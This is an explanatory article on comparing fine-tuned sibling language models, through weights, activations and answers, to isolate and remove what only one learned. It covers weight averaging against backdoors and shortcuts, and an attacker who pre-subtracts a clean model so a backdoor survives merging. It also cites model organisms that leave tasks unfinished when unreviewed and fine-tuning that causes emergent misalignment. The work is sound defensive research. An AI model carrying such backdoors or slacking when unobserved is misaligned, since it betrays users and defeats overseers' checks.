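# Comparing fine-tuned sibling models to find and remove what only one of them learned

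## Sibling models and what a comparison between them can show

Sibling models are machine-learning models fine-tuned separately from the same base model, which is a trained neural network. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as medical questions or Python code. Siblings share most of their abilities, partly because they inherited them from the base and partly because their fine-tuning taught them some of the same things. Each also learns behaviours of its own, some of which are the purpose of the training. Others are unwelcome, such as a tendency to overlook flaws in what the user says, or a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

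Model diffing means comparing two or more models to find out how they differ, especially in their internal workings. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) explains that the name comes from the "diff" tools programmers use to review only the changed lines of a program. Ordinary evaluations find only the faults that their designers thought to test for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) presents model diffing as a remedy, since a systematic comparison can reveal differences that nobody was looking for.

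A developer with several sibling models can also try to repair a faulty one by using a comparison to locate what only that model learned, then removing it. Averaging the weights of all the siblings into a single model takes less effort and may weaken the unwanted behavior. Locating the behavior is worth the extra effort only if the comparison separates it from everything else that fine-tuning changed, which depends heavily on which models the faulty one is compared with. There is little direct evidence, because most published work on model diffing compares a fine-tuned model with its base, and only a handful of studies compare siblings with one another.

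### Weights, activations and logits

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that training adjusts and ordinary use leaves unchanged. A language model has from a hundred million to many billions of them, in large matrices that make up its layers. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. At the end it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which is a score for that token as the next one in the text. A last step, softmax, converts these scores into probabilities. The method in *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the logits of a fine-tuned model with those of its base over many texts, and ranks the tokens that best characterise what fine-tuning changed.

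Unlike a model's weights, its activations and logits depend on the input, so comparing them between siblings shows only how the models differ on the texts someone chose to run.

Because siblings have the same architecture, their weights correspond one to one and a researcher can subtract them. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a fine-tuned model's task vector as its weights minus the base model's weights: τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base). Adding τ to the base gives back the fine-tuned model. Adding λτ, with λ between 0 and 1, applies part of the change, and a negative λ pushes the model away from the task. Subtracting one sibling's weights from another's cancels the base weights and leaves the difference between their task vectors.

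### What "unique" can mean

Whether a behaviour counts as unique depends on which models are compared, so adding a sibling can turn a unique behaviour into a shared one without changing the model that has it. Anthropic's researchers found an internal feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controls pro-government censorship, and found no counterpart in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then found a feature that works the same way in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, so a comparison of the two Chinese models would class it as shared. Similarly, for weights, *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) splits task vectors into shared and unique components, and defines "shared" relative to the pool of task vectors being compared.

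The word also covers claims about behaviour, about internal features and about weights, and none of these implies the others.

Comparing how siblings behave reveals only the differences that the chosen prompts bring out. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five model organisms (models with a deliberately planted behaviour, used for testing research methods) from Qwen3-8B. Each had a fault, such as leaving tasks unfinished, that appeared only when the instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. For each organism they also trained a control without the fault from the same base model. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt brought out the fault at indistinguishable rates in organism and control. But when the researchers trained both a little further on open examples of the fault, updating only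 5% of the parameters, the organism took it up more readily than the control in all five pairs.

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. A feature found in only one model may not drive that model's behaviour. Anthropic's comparison of Llama and the Chinese model Qwen, which are not siblings, also found a feature for "American exceptionalism" that only Llama had. Amplifying the feature while Llama wrote, a technique known as steering, made it assert American superiority, but suppressing the feature had no notable effect. Sibling models can also differ in a feature that neither relies on. A comparison can also wrongly identify a feature as unique to one model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and that current methods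 for learning dictionaries of features cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one.

Siblings differ most readily in their weights. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained siblings of Qwen3-4B on the same solutions to maths problems with the same objective and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The cosine between two siblings' weight updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated, was between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the learning rate. Yet a model with weights halfway between those of the two runs did practically as well as either. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) reports an even lower cosine, 0.026, between runs that differed only in seed, but the changes those runs made to the network's predictions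 correlated at 0.934.

Both studies used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes each original matrix and trains two small matrices whose product is added to it. One of the small matrices starts from random values and barely changes during training, so each run's update points in a different direction regardless of what the run learns. Weight changes also don't reliably track behaviour over time. When the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) pushed models into misaligned behaviour and back, the shifts in LoRA cosine similarity did not consistently coincide with the switches in behaviour.

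### Shared part, unique part and noise

A simple equation helps to keep these things apart. Write the task vector of sibling i as

τᵢ = s + uᵢ + εᵢ

Here s is the part that all siblings share, uᵢ is what only sibling i learned, and εᵢ is training noise, meaning whatever would change if someone repeated the run with another seed. The equation alone does not determine the split, because adding any vector to s and subtracting it from every uᵢ gives the same task vectors. A researcher therefore has to decide what counts as shared, either by convention or with a control run.

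Consider a toy network with four weights, three siblings and no noise. Let s = (4, 0, 0, 0), u₁ = (0, 3, 0, 0), u₂ = (0, 0, 3, 0) and u₃ = (0, 0, 0, 3), where u₁ is the unwanted habit.

Sibling 1 minus the base gives (4, 3, 0, 0). This vector includes the habit, which accounts for only 9 of its 25 units of squared length, or 36%. Subtracting the whole vector from sibling 1 would remove the habit along with everything useful the sibling learned.

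The mean of the other two task vectors is (4, 0, 1.5, 1.5), and sibling 1 minus that mean is (0, 3, −1.5, −1.5). The subtraction cancels the shared part, and sibling 1's habit makes up two thirds of the squared length of the difference. The last two entries are the habits of siblings 2 and 3 with a minus sign. They don't show that sibling 1 lost anything, because it never had those habits. Subtracting this difference from sibling 1 would remove its habit but add half of each of the other siblings' habits to the repaired model. Including more siblings in the mean would reduce how much of each habit is added.

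A comparison of only two siblings is ambiguous. Sibling 1 minus sibling 2 is (0, 3, −3, 0), which could equally mean that sibling 1 gained something in the second weight or that sibling 2 lost something there. A third sibling helps distinguish these cases. Sibling 1 minus sibling 3 is (0, 3, 0, −3), and sibling 2 minus sibling 3 is (0, 0, 3, −3). The second entry is 3 in both differences that involve sibling 1 and 0 in the difference between siblings 2 and 3, so sibling 1 is the one that differs in that weight.

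Siblings 2 and 3 might still both have lost something that sibling 1 kept, and only a comparison with the base model can show whether they did. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on everyday instruction data that contained no safety-related questions. Every fine-tuned model complied with more harmful requests than its base did. If two siblings had lost their refusals in this way and a third had kept them, refusing would be unique to the third sibling, even though it would be the only one that had not changed in this respect.

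Real training adds the noise term, which looks fairly orderly in vision models. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, 50 times on the same images with different seeds. The runs all ended at almost the same distance from their centre, 13.133 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and the geometry implies that the deviations of any two runs are perpendicular. The mean of two runs lay 9.192 from the centre, and the mean of five lay 5.633. These distances are close to what independent noise would produce, since averaging divides such noise by the square root of the number of runs.

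If noise behaves like this, the cosine between two runs on the same data equals the fraction of their squared length that they share. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) reports cosines of 0.54 to 0.56 between CLIP task vectors for the same task, so a little under half of each vector's squared length would be noise. By the same calculation, the Qwen3-4B runs of Nikolich and colleagues shared only 7 to 36% of their squared length.

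*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports the most complete measurement for language models. Altaf trained all the weights of two small models on instructions, Wikipedia text or Python code, then measured how much the 16 strongest output directions of the weight changes overlapped between each pair of runs. An overlap of 1 means identical.

| Pair of runs | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
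|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data, other seed and sample | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |
| Different kinds of data | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Random directions (both models) | 0.02–0.04 | 0.02–0.04 |

The overlap between unlike datasets is well above chance, which suggests a shared part. The overlap is higher between datasets of the same kind, which suggests another part that depends on the training data. Most of the remaining gap between the overlap and 1 is noise of various kinds. On Qwen the part that depends on the data is small, so subtracting one model's weights from another's is less likely to reveal a habit that only one of them learned.

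### Choosing the reference

Someone who suspects sibling 1 can compare it with the base, with a matched control, with unrelated siblings, or with a repeat of its own training run. A matched control is a model trained by the same recipe without the suspect data. A repeat run keeps the suspect data and changes only the seed. In the toy example the four choices give these results:

| Reference | Difference | What cancels | What stays hidden |
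|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (4, 3, 0, 0) | What the base already knew | Flaws of the base |
| Matched control | (0, 3, 0, 0) | Effects of the rest of the recipe | Flaws of the base and of the rest of the recipe |
| Siblings 2 and 3 | (0, 3, −1.5, −1.5) | The part common to all three | Any flaw that all three share |
| Repeat run | (0, 0, 0, 0), plus noise | Everything the recipe taught | The habit itself |

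The base is usually the easiest reference to obtain, but one has to check that it is the right one. When Altaf checked released models from the OLMo 2 family, the fine-tuned 1B model had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main published version of its supposed base. The two had not started from the same random initialisation. A checkpoint from a later stage of the base's training matched at 0.995. Stable rank, a measure of how concentrated a weight change is, barely distinguished the false difference from the genuine one, at 0.077 against 0.080. In behavioural comparisons, a base that has not learned to hold a conversation also needs different prompts from its descendants. Altaf tested the base version of Qwen3-0.6B on maths with eight examples in plain text and the instruction-trained version in its chat format, and the format may account for part of any gap between two such scores.

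None of the comparisons in the table can reveal what the base and the siblings have in common, which can be a great deal. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two unrelated base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on both its own and the other's instruction data, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect. The results clustered much more tightly by base model than by instruction data, with scores of 0.104 and 0.028 on a standard measure of cluster quality, compared with 0.014 for random groups. A bias shared by the base and its siblings shows up only in a comparison with a model from another family. Kane and colleagues made such a comparison when they used Qwen and OLMo models as controls for Google's Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express apparent distress in long conversations. Researchers can compare the behaviour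 or learning speed of models with different architectures, but they can't simply subtract one model's weights from the other's.

A matched control gives the cleanest difference. Pawlak and colleagues, for example, define their "backdoor vector" as the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned on the same task. Controls also guard against false explanations. Altaf trained a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and trained a control on the same pairs with the labels swapped in a random half of them. On held-out pairs, the first model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time, while the control was at chance. Yet the two models' weight changes had almost the same size and shape, so a researcher without the control could easily have mistaken that shape for a sign of preference learning. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions of a dataset but replaced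 the human answers with the base model's own. Harmfulness then rose far less or not at all, which indicates that the earlier rise came from the new content rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning.

The weakness of a matched control is that researchers must know or guess which data to leave out, and then do another training run. The replacement data must also match the original closely. *An Emergent Mirage* found that misaligned behaviour after narrow fine-tuning was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A replacement dataset that differs in such a property would introduce another difference between the siblings.

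Unrelated siblings are the natural choice when no control exists. Kane and colleagues also tried dropping the controls. They trained each of their five organisms briefly on examples of all five faults and checked which fault each one learned most completely. For four of the five, it was the fault planted in that organism. The fifth fault, leaving tasks unfinished, was hard for all the models to learn, including the one that had it.

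Comparing sibling models with one another cannot reveal a flaw they all share. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medical, finance and sports data, which gave misaligned answers to prompts outside those subjects 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. Compared with the base model, each of the three had moved towards the misaligned answer on at least 49 of 50 test pairs. A comparison of only the three siblings would show a gap of less than eight points and suggest that the finance model has a mild problem. A sibling comparison therefore also needs a comparison with the base model, even when the aim is only to isolate what one sibling learned.

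### How much repeat runs differ

A difference between siblings means little unless we know how much two runs of the same recipe differ. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) therefore treats repeat runs, which differ only in the seed, as the control condition. In that paper, the variation from training was roughly twice as large as the error bar that papers usually report, which leaves out differences between runs.

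In the best-known demonstration, an older one, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test, but between 0.0% and 66.2% on sentences with subject and object swapped. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts later work which found that the runs that used syntax and those that relied on the words alone lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of good weights with worse ones in between. Seed noise was a small scatter around one centre in the CLIP runs, but here it separated the siblings into distinct groups. A sibling can therefore learn a habit that no other sibling has because of its random seed, and a search of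 its training data will find no cause.

Safety scores vary in the same way. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through one dataset, the model fulfilled a share of 0.73 of the requests with one seed and 0.82 with another. If two siblings had been trained on different data, a gap of that size would look like an effect of the data. Some of the variation came from randomness in generating answers, since repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores. Those scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for their base models.

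The margin of error depends on the behaviour being measured. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that, across five seeds, the variance in accuracy was 18.22 on one language task and 0.07 on another. The larger variance corresponds to a standard deviation of more than four points. The choice of test questions also matters. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Adjusting for luck with the particular test questions reduced these estimates to 0.21 and 2.08, so most of the smaller model's variation came from the test set, while the larger model's runs differed in actual quality.

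Repeat runs are expensive, and Itzhak and colleagues note that comparisons across several seeds are rare for large models. They used only three seeds per setting. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, but the average over the three still correlated with the scores of the original fine-tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

Siblings that share a seed look more alike in their weights than their training warrants. Nikolich and colleagues found that two different training objectives run with the same seed gave weight updates with a cosine similarity of 0.996, while one objective run with two seeds gave 0.07 to 0.36. Comparing a suspect model with a matched control that starts from the same seed should therefore cancel some of the noise as well as what both models learned, at least under LoRA. A second pair of runs with a different seed is needed to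 establish whether the remaining difference is more than an accident of the first seed.

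## What averaging removes and what it leaves

Weight averaging merges sibling models into a single model whose every weight is the mean of the siblings' values for that weight. It requires no diagnosis: a developer can do it without knowing which sibling is faulty or what the fault is, and without any further training. If each sibling's task vector is the sum of a shared part s, a unique part uᵢ and noise εᵢ, the average of n siblings is

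θ(average) = θ(base) + s + (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n + (ε₁ + … + εₙ)/n

Averaging the task vectors of n siblings leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks each unique part to 1/n of its size. The three siblings in the toy example had the task vectors (4, 3, 0, 0), (4, 0, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 3), so their mean is (4, 1, 1, 1). Sibling 1's unwanted habit falls from 3 to 1, and from 36% of the vector's squared length to about 5%. But the average also contains a third of the habits of siblings 2 and 3, which sibling 1 never had. Replacing all three siblings with the average therefore exposes every user to a weak form of all three habits.

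The method works only if the weights between two siblings also make a good model. *Plato's Form* (2026) cites earlier work which found that separately fine-tuned models often stay in one region of low loss, meaning low error on the training task. Some do not, such as the BERT runs that ended up in separate regions.

### Why a behaviour can disappear early

Shrinking a weight change to a third of its size can stop the resulting behaviour entirely, rather than making it a third as frequent. Suppose that, on a triggered input, the base model's logit for the planted answer is 4 below its logit for the correct one, and that the sibling's weight change adds 10 to the planted answer's logit. The planted answer is then 6 ahead. If the effect is proportional to the weight change, a third of the change adds only 3.3, which leaves the planted answer 0.7 behind, and a model that always picks the highest-scoring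 token would never give it. With half of the change, which adds 5, that model would always give it. The behaviour stops once the change falls below 40% of its original size.

Most chat models sample tokens according to their probabilities, which makes the switch less abrupt. If those two answers were the only options, the planted one would have a probability of 34% with the habit at a third of its full strength, 73% at half and 99.8% at full strength.

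Averaging can also shrink the effect more than it shrinks the weight changes. If one altered layer detects the trigger and a later altered layer turns that signal into the planted answer, the effect depends on the product of the two changes. Reducing each change to a third of its size then reduces the effect to a ninth.

The threshold is not guaranteed to be higher than the faulty sibling's share of the average. If the base had scored the planted answer only 1 below the correct one, a tenth of the habit would have been enough to make them tie.

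Research has found that merging models removes some fingerprints and leaves others. A fingerprint is a secret question with an unusual answer, which a model's owner plants in it to recognise copies later. A thief might merge the model with another to hide its origin, so researchers test whether fingerprints survive merging. *CTCC* (2025) reports that fingerprints weaken as the fingerprinted model's share of the merge falls, and that a type called HashChain already fails when that share is 80%. By contrast, *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of the 1,024 fingerprints planted in Llama-3.1-8B survived when the fingerprinted model made up at least half of a merge. The other model was either the base model or its instruction-tuned version, which is a sibling of the fingerprinted model.

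Two features of that experiment probably helped the answers survive. Nasery and colleagues chose uncommon but sensible answers, to which the original model already gave an average probability of 1.4%, so a small push could make them the most likely. To protect the model's other abilities, they also mixed its weights with those of the base after every training step, giving the base a three-quarters share, so the planted answers had to work despite repeated dilution.

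Whether a fingerprint survives merging also depends on its trigger and on which sibling carries it. *DNF* (2026) merged fingerprinted models with instruction-tuned models of the same architecture and found that fingerprints tied to rare tokens were much more robust. It attributes this to those fingerprints being less entangled with the model's general behaviour. *MergePrint* (2024) merged Llama-2-7B-chat with its sibling WizardMath, a maths model, and found that fingerprints planted in the chat model survived considerably better than those planted in WizardMath.

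### Shortcuts, biases and memorised text

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) introduced the idea of using averaging to remove unwanted behaviour. They proposed that averaging preserves what siblings share and tends to erase what they do not. They fine-tuned siblings from BERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative, and planted a different shortcut in each. Each shortcut was a rule about special tokens inserted into the reviews. Under the "single token" rule, one token meant negative and another meant positive. Under "ordered pair", the label depended on which of the two tokens came first. Under "token in context", a token counted only if a third one was also present. They trained each sibling until it scored above 95% on reviews whose labels followed its rule.

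The researchers then tested models at points along the straight line between two siblings' weights. When the two shortcuts were independent of each other, accuracy on ordinary reviews held up along the whole line, but both shortcuts were gone around the middle. As a control, they trained two siblings that shared the token-in-context shortcut and each had one other shortcut. The shared shortcut survived the merge with a small drop in accuracy while the other two mostly disappeared, so averaging doesn't remove a shortcut just because it is artificial.

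Another pair shows that siblings can behave alike without sharing a habit that averaging would preserve. One had learned the single-token rule and the other the token-in-context rule. Both scored perfectly on the token-in-context test, because the single-token rule also gives the right answers there. But accuracy on the planted rules dropped for some weighted averages of the two models, where one rule gave way to the other.

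Averaging six siblings, each with a different shortcut, brought accuracy on every shortcut close to chance. The averaged model was also significantly better on ordinary reviews than the individual siblings. A single model trained on the siblings' combined data lost only a few of the shortcuts.

Zaman and colleagues also tested whether averaging reduces social biases. They trained one BERT classifier on tweets in which men had written 80% of the positive examples and women 80% of the negative ones, and another on tweets with the same imbalance between young and old authors. They scored bias by how much more often the classifier gave each label to one group than to the other. Averaging the two models cut the age bias from 0.185 to 0.063 and the gender bias from 0.122 to 0.047, and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point.

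Both averages were unequal, with the age-biased model given a weight of 0.3 in the first result and 0.4 in the second. The researchers chose these weights by measuring the biases, which requires knowing the authors' age and gender. Training one model on both datasets reduced the gender bias further, to 0.033, and gave higher accuracy. Combining the data made each imbalance milder, but combining datasets with different planted shortcuts left every shortcut rule intact.

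For memorisation, they fine-tuned sibling models from GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles each, 1,000 of them shared by all. Their memorisation score compares how well a model predicts an article with how well the original GPT-2 does. It is 1 if the two do equally well and lower if the model has memorised the article. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

| Model | Articles only one sibling saw | Articles all siblings saw | Perplexity on new articles |
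|---|---|---|---|
| One sibling | 0.22 | 0.22 | 35.3–35.8 |
| Average of two | 0.48 | 0.23 | 31.6 |
| Average of three | 0.66 | 0.24 | 30.6 |
| Average of four | 0.76 | 0.24 | 30.2 |
| Original GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 23.5 |

Averaging preserved nearly all of the models' memory of the shared articles but removed much of their memory of the rest, with more lost as more siblings were averaged. On a logarithmic scale, averages of two, three and four siblings retained 47%, 28% and 18% of one sibling's advantage over the original GPT-2 on its own articles, a little less than that sibling's share of the weights. The shortcuts disappeared more completely, partly because the researchers measured them by accuracy, which changes only when the model's top answer changes, whereas a likelihood score reflects every small shift. A habit that no longer appears in a model's answers may therefore still be detectable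 in its token probabilities.

To find out why averaging treats shared and unshared knowledge differently, Zaman and colleagues estimated which weights each kind uses. They used Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to a small change in a given weight. They calculated it on 200 ordinary reviews, then on copies with the labels reversed and shortcut tokens added, so that only the shortcut gave the right answer. They compared siblings by overlap, which ranges from 0 if two siblings rely on entirely different weights to 1 if they rely on the same ones. The overlap was 0.81 for the ordinary task and 0.69 for the two shortcuts in one pair, and 0.77 and 0.68 in the other.

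The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is based on only two pairs, and an overlap of almost 0.7 is still high. Unlike the habits in the toy example, real habits don't occupy separate weights. The siblings seem to use many of the same weights for different shortcuts, so averaging may make their changes interfere with one another as well as shrink.

### Averaging away a backdoor

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, applied the same idea to backdoors. They fine-tuned BERT on four classification datasets: SST-2, offensive tweets (OLID), news topics (AG News) and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). For each dataset they trained one clean sibling and five backdoored ones, each with a different kind of trigger, and poisoned 20% of the training examples. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model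 gives the planted answer. The results for SST-2 were as follows:

| Trigger | Backdoored sibling | Averaged with the clean sibling | Average of all six | Clean sibling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| A fixed sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| An unusual sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonym substitutions | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
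| Several words typical of the target label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

The last column is the realistic minimum, since even a clean model sometimes gives the planted answer by mistake when a trigger has garbled the text. Across the four datasets, averaging all six siblings cut the mean success rate from about 95% to 26%. The paper's headline figure of about 75% comes from this drop. The clean siblings' rate was 20%, so averaging removed roughly nine tenths of what the backdoors had added. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by about one percentage point at most.

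The clean sibling contributed surprisingly little to the average of six. Averaging only the five backdoored siblings still cut the success rate of the rare-word trigger to 17.3% and that of the fixed sentence to 4.0%. All five backdoors aimed at the same wrong label, but only one of the five siblings had learned to link any given trigger to it.

When only two siblings are averaged, the result depends heavily on the second one. Arora and colleagues merged their backdoored SST-2 models with clean siblings trained on other review datasets. For the rare-word trigger, an equal merge with a sibling trained on IMDB film reviews left the backdoor's success rate at 99.5%, while an equal merge with one trained on Amazon product reviews reduced it to 78.0%. With two clean siblings, the rate fell to between 22.3% and 53.8%, depending on the pair, and with all three it fell to 13.1%.

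The length of training also matters. A model trained on the backdoor for nine epochs (passes through the data) still had a success rate of 67.3% after merging with a clean sibling trained for three. Longer training may have given the planted answer a big enough lead that half the weight change could preserve it. This was much less of a problem with six siblings. Across 200 sampled combinations of models trained for different lengths of time, the averages usually came close to the clean sibling's rate.

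The method also worked on larger models. With LoRA versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, averaging six models left attack success rates between 3% and 39% on SST-2, much as with BERT. The researchers also tested backdoored models that wrote a harmful phrase when they saw a trigger. Averaging one with a clean model cut the attack success rate from 98.5% to 2.0%. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the average scored 55.5%, which was better than the backdoored model's 50.0% but worse than the clean model's 61.8%, so someone who already had the clean model would have lost accuracy by merging.

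Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in models that grade other models' answers. In *BadJudge*, they averaged two poisoned siblings of Mistral-7B in equal parts, which cut attack success from 93.8% to 0% without reducing clean accuracy.

### Making a clean sibling to order

Arora and colleagues' method needs other models with the same architecture and task. These may not exist, and many developers have only the faulty model. *Lethe*, a defence published in 2026 by Chen, Sun and colleagues, trains the missing sibling. In its scenario, a customer gives a base model and training data to an outside company, which returns a backdoored model. The customer still has the data, so they can fine-tune a clean sibling with LoRA on about 10% of it and merge it with the backdoored model. The default merging method is spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets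 of weights instead of a straight line. When the weights are nearly parallel, this is almost the same as a weighted average.

*Lethe* also picks out keywords from the user's input and appends their dictionary definitions to the prompt, which is meant to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. The researchers tested the merge and the definitions separately, and the merge accounted for most of the defence's effect. The table gives success rates for an attack that requires several trigger words in different parts of the prompt, on a task of recognising emotions in tweets.

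| Model | Backdoored | Merge alone | Added text alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 74.9% | 4.7% | 61.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 12.9% | 98.2% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 100% | 1.8% | 100% | 1.2% |

Across five models, five attacks and two classification datasets, merging alone kept attack success rates at or below 13%. It was slightly less reliable in open conversation, where it reduced the success rate of a multi-turn attack from 75% to 17% on DeepSeek-R1 and from 38% to 9% on Llama-2. These results are better than those Arora and colleagues got by merging BERT with one clean sibling, though the models, attacks and merging methods all differ.

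On Llama-3-8B, the full method cut attack success from 100% to 1.7% and lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 90.7%. On Llama-2-13B, an older model and the largest in the study, attack success fell to 5.2%. These models are small by 2026 standards, and the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

The customer can use *Lethe* without knowing whether a model has a backdoor. Applying it to Llama-2 models without one changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, the method needs trustworthy data. Replacing the clean examples with 1,600 written by GPT-5 raised the attack's success rate from 3.1% to 6.7% and lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 86.2%.

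An attacker who expects the merge can prepare for it. Chen and colleagues simulated an attacker who trains a clean model and subtracts it from the backdoored model before delivery, so that the customer's merge puts back what the attacker took out. The backdoor then survived more often, at 15.3% in the results table but 8.59% in the paper's text, though both figures are far below the original 100%.

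### Shared habits and lone skills

Averaging removes less of a habit when more siblings have it. If k of n siblings have it at equal strength, the average keeps k/n of it. In the toy example, giving sibling 2 the same unwanted habit as sibling 1 would leave 2 units of it in the average instead of 1. Adding siblings helps only if they lack the habit, and siblings that share a data source or a training recipe may well have it too.

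Sibling models can share unwanted behaviour even when their training data look quite different. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* examined medical, finance and sports siblings and ranked their attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) by how much they contributed to misaligned answers. Three heads were among the top five in all three siblings. Replacing the output of each sibling's top five heads with the base model's cut misaligned answers by about three quarters in the finance and sports models and by two fifths in the medical one. The study did not average the siblings, but averaging is unlikely to remove a trait that depends on the same components in all three.

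Averaging also weakens useful skills that only one sibling has learned. If u₂ in the toy example were the ability to write Python code, averaging would shrink it to a third, along with the fault in sibling 1. Zaman and colleagues tested an extreme case by merging a sibling that could classify film reviews with a model whose weights they had shifted at random. As the random model's share grew, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, just as it did for the planted shortcut. In most of the successful experiments, the siblings had all learned the same task, so they shared the useful skill but not the fault. A developer who averages one sibling trained for medicine with another trained for programming could weaken both skills, because the siblings don't share them.

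Some skills survive averaging even though only one model learned them, for the same reason that some habits do. When *MergePrint* merged Llama-2-7B-chat with WizardMath, performance on safety tests did not decline even when the chat model's share of the merge was small.

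## Comparing the models' answers

The most direct way to find a behavior that only one sibling has is to give all the siblings the same prompts and look for systematic differences in their answers. This requires no access to weights or activations, so it works even on models that a company offers only through its servers. Reading thousands of pairs of answers takes people a long time, so recent methods use another language model for most of it.

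### From pairs of answers to hypotheses

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) described an early version of this method for comparing chatbots. GPT-4o read small batches of paired answers and proposed traits on which the two models differed, such as formality or friendliness. Two other models then judged each trait on separate prompts. Language-model judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

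Dunlap and colleagues tested the method by comparing ChatGPT's answers with human ones and checking the results against ten differences found by 200 human annotators. *VibeCheck* recovered most of them. It missed that ChatGPT makes up facts and reads questions too literally, probably because GPT-4o, which proposed the differences, has similar weaknesses. A model from the same family as the siblings may therefore be a poor choice for this step.

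Kempf and colleagues adapted the method in 2026. Their version has five steps:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists the ways in which they differ.
3. A clustering program groups differences with similar meanings. It ignores which model each one refers to, so "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" land in the same group.
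4. Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers", and assigns it to the model that most of the differences in the group named. If that model accounts for less than 65% of them, the program drops the group.
5. A language-model judge checks each hypothesis, first on the original answers and then on answers to 500 new prompts. The judge doesn't know which model the hypothesis is about, and the order of the two answers is random.

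With three or more siblings, a researcher can run these steps on every pair and look for hypotheses that distinguish one sibling from all the others. Published tests of such pipelines have only compared a modified model with its original, or two releases of one product.

### Why the test needs new prompts

A hypothesis drawn from a set of answers will nearly always fit those answers. Suppose two models are identical, so their answers differ only because of random choices made during writing. A language model reads 20 pairs of their answers and considers 100 traits, each equally likely to be stronger in either answer. By chance alone, about four traits will be stronger in the same model's answer in at least 15 of the 20 pairs. The language model will report those four, and a test on the same 20 pairs will confirm them. On 20 new pairs, each would be stronger in that model's answer about ten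 times.

The new answers also have to come from new prompts. A model's answers to the same prompt often resemble each other, so a hypothesis about one will tend to fit the others. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, therefore put all the answers to each prompt on the same side of the split.

Testing many hypotheses at once lets some false ones pass by luck, even on new prompts. At the usual 5% threshold, one false hypothesis in 20 does. Pope and colleagues proposed 135 hypotheses from one of their sets of prompts, so about seven would have passed even if the two models had been identical.

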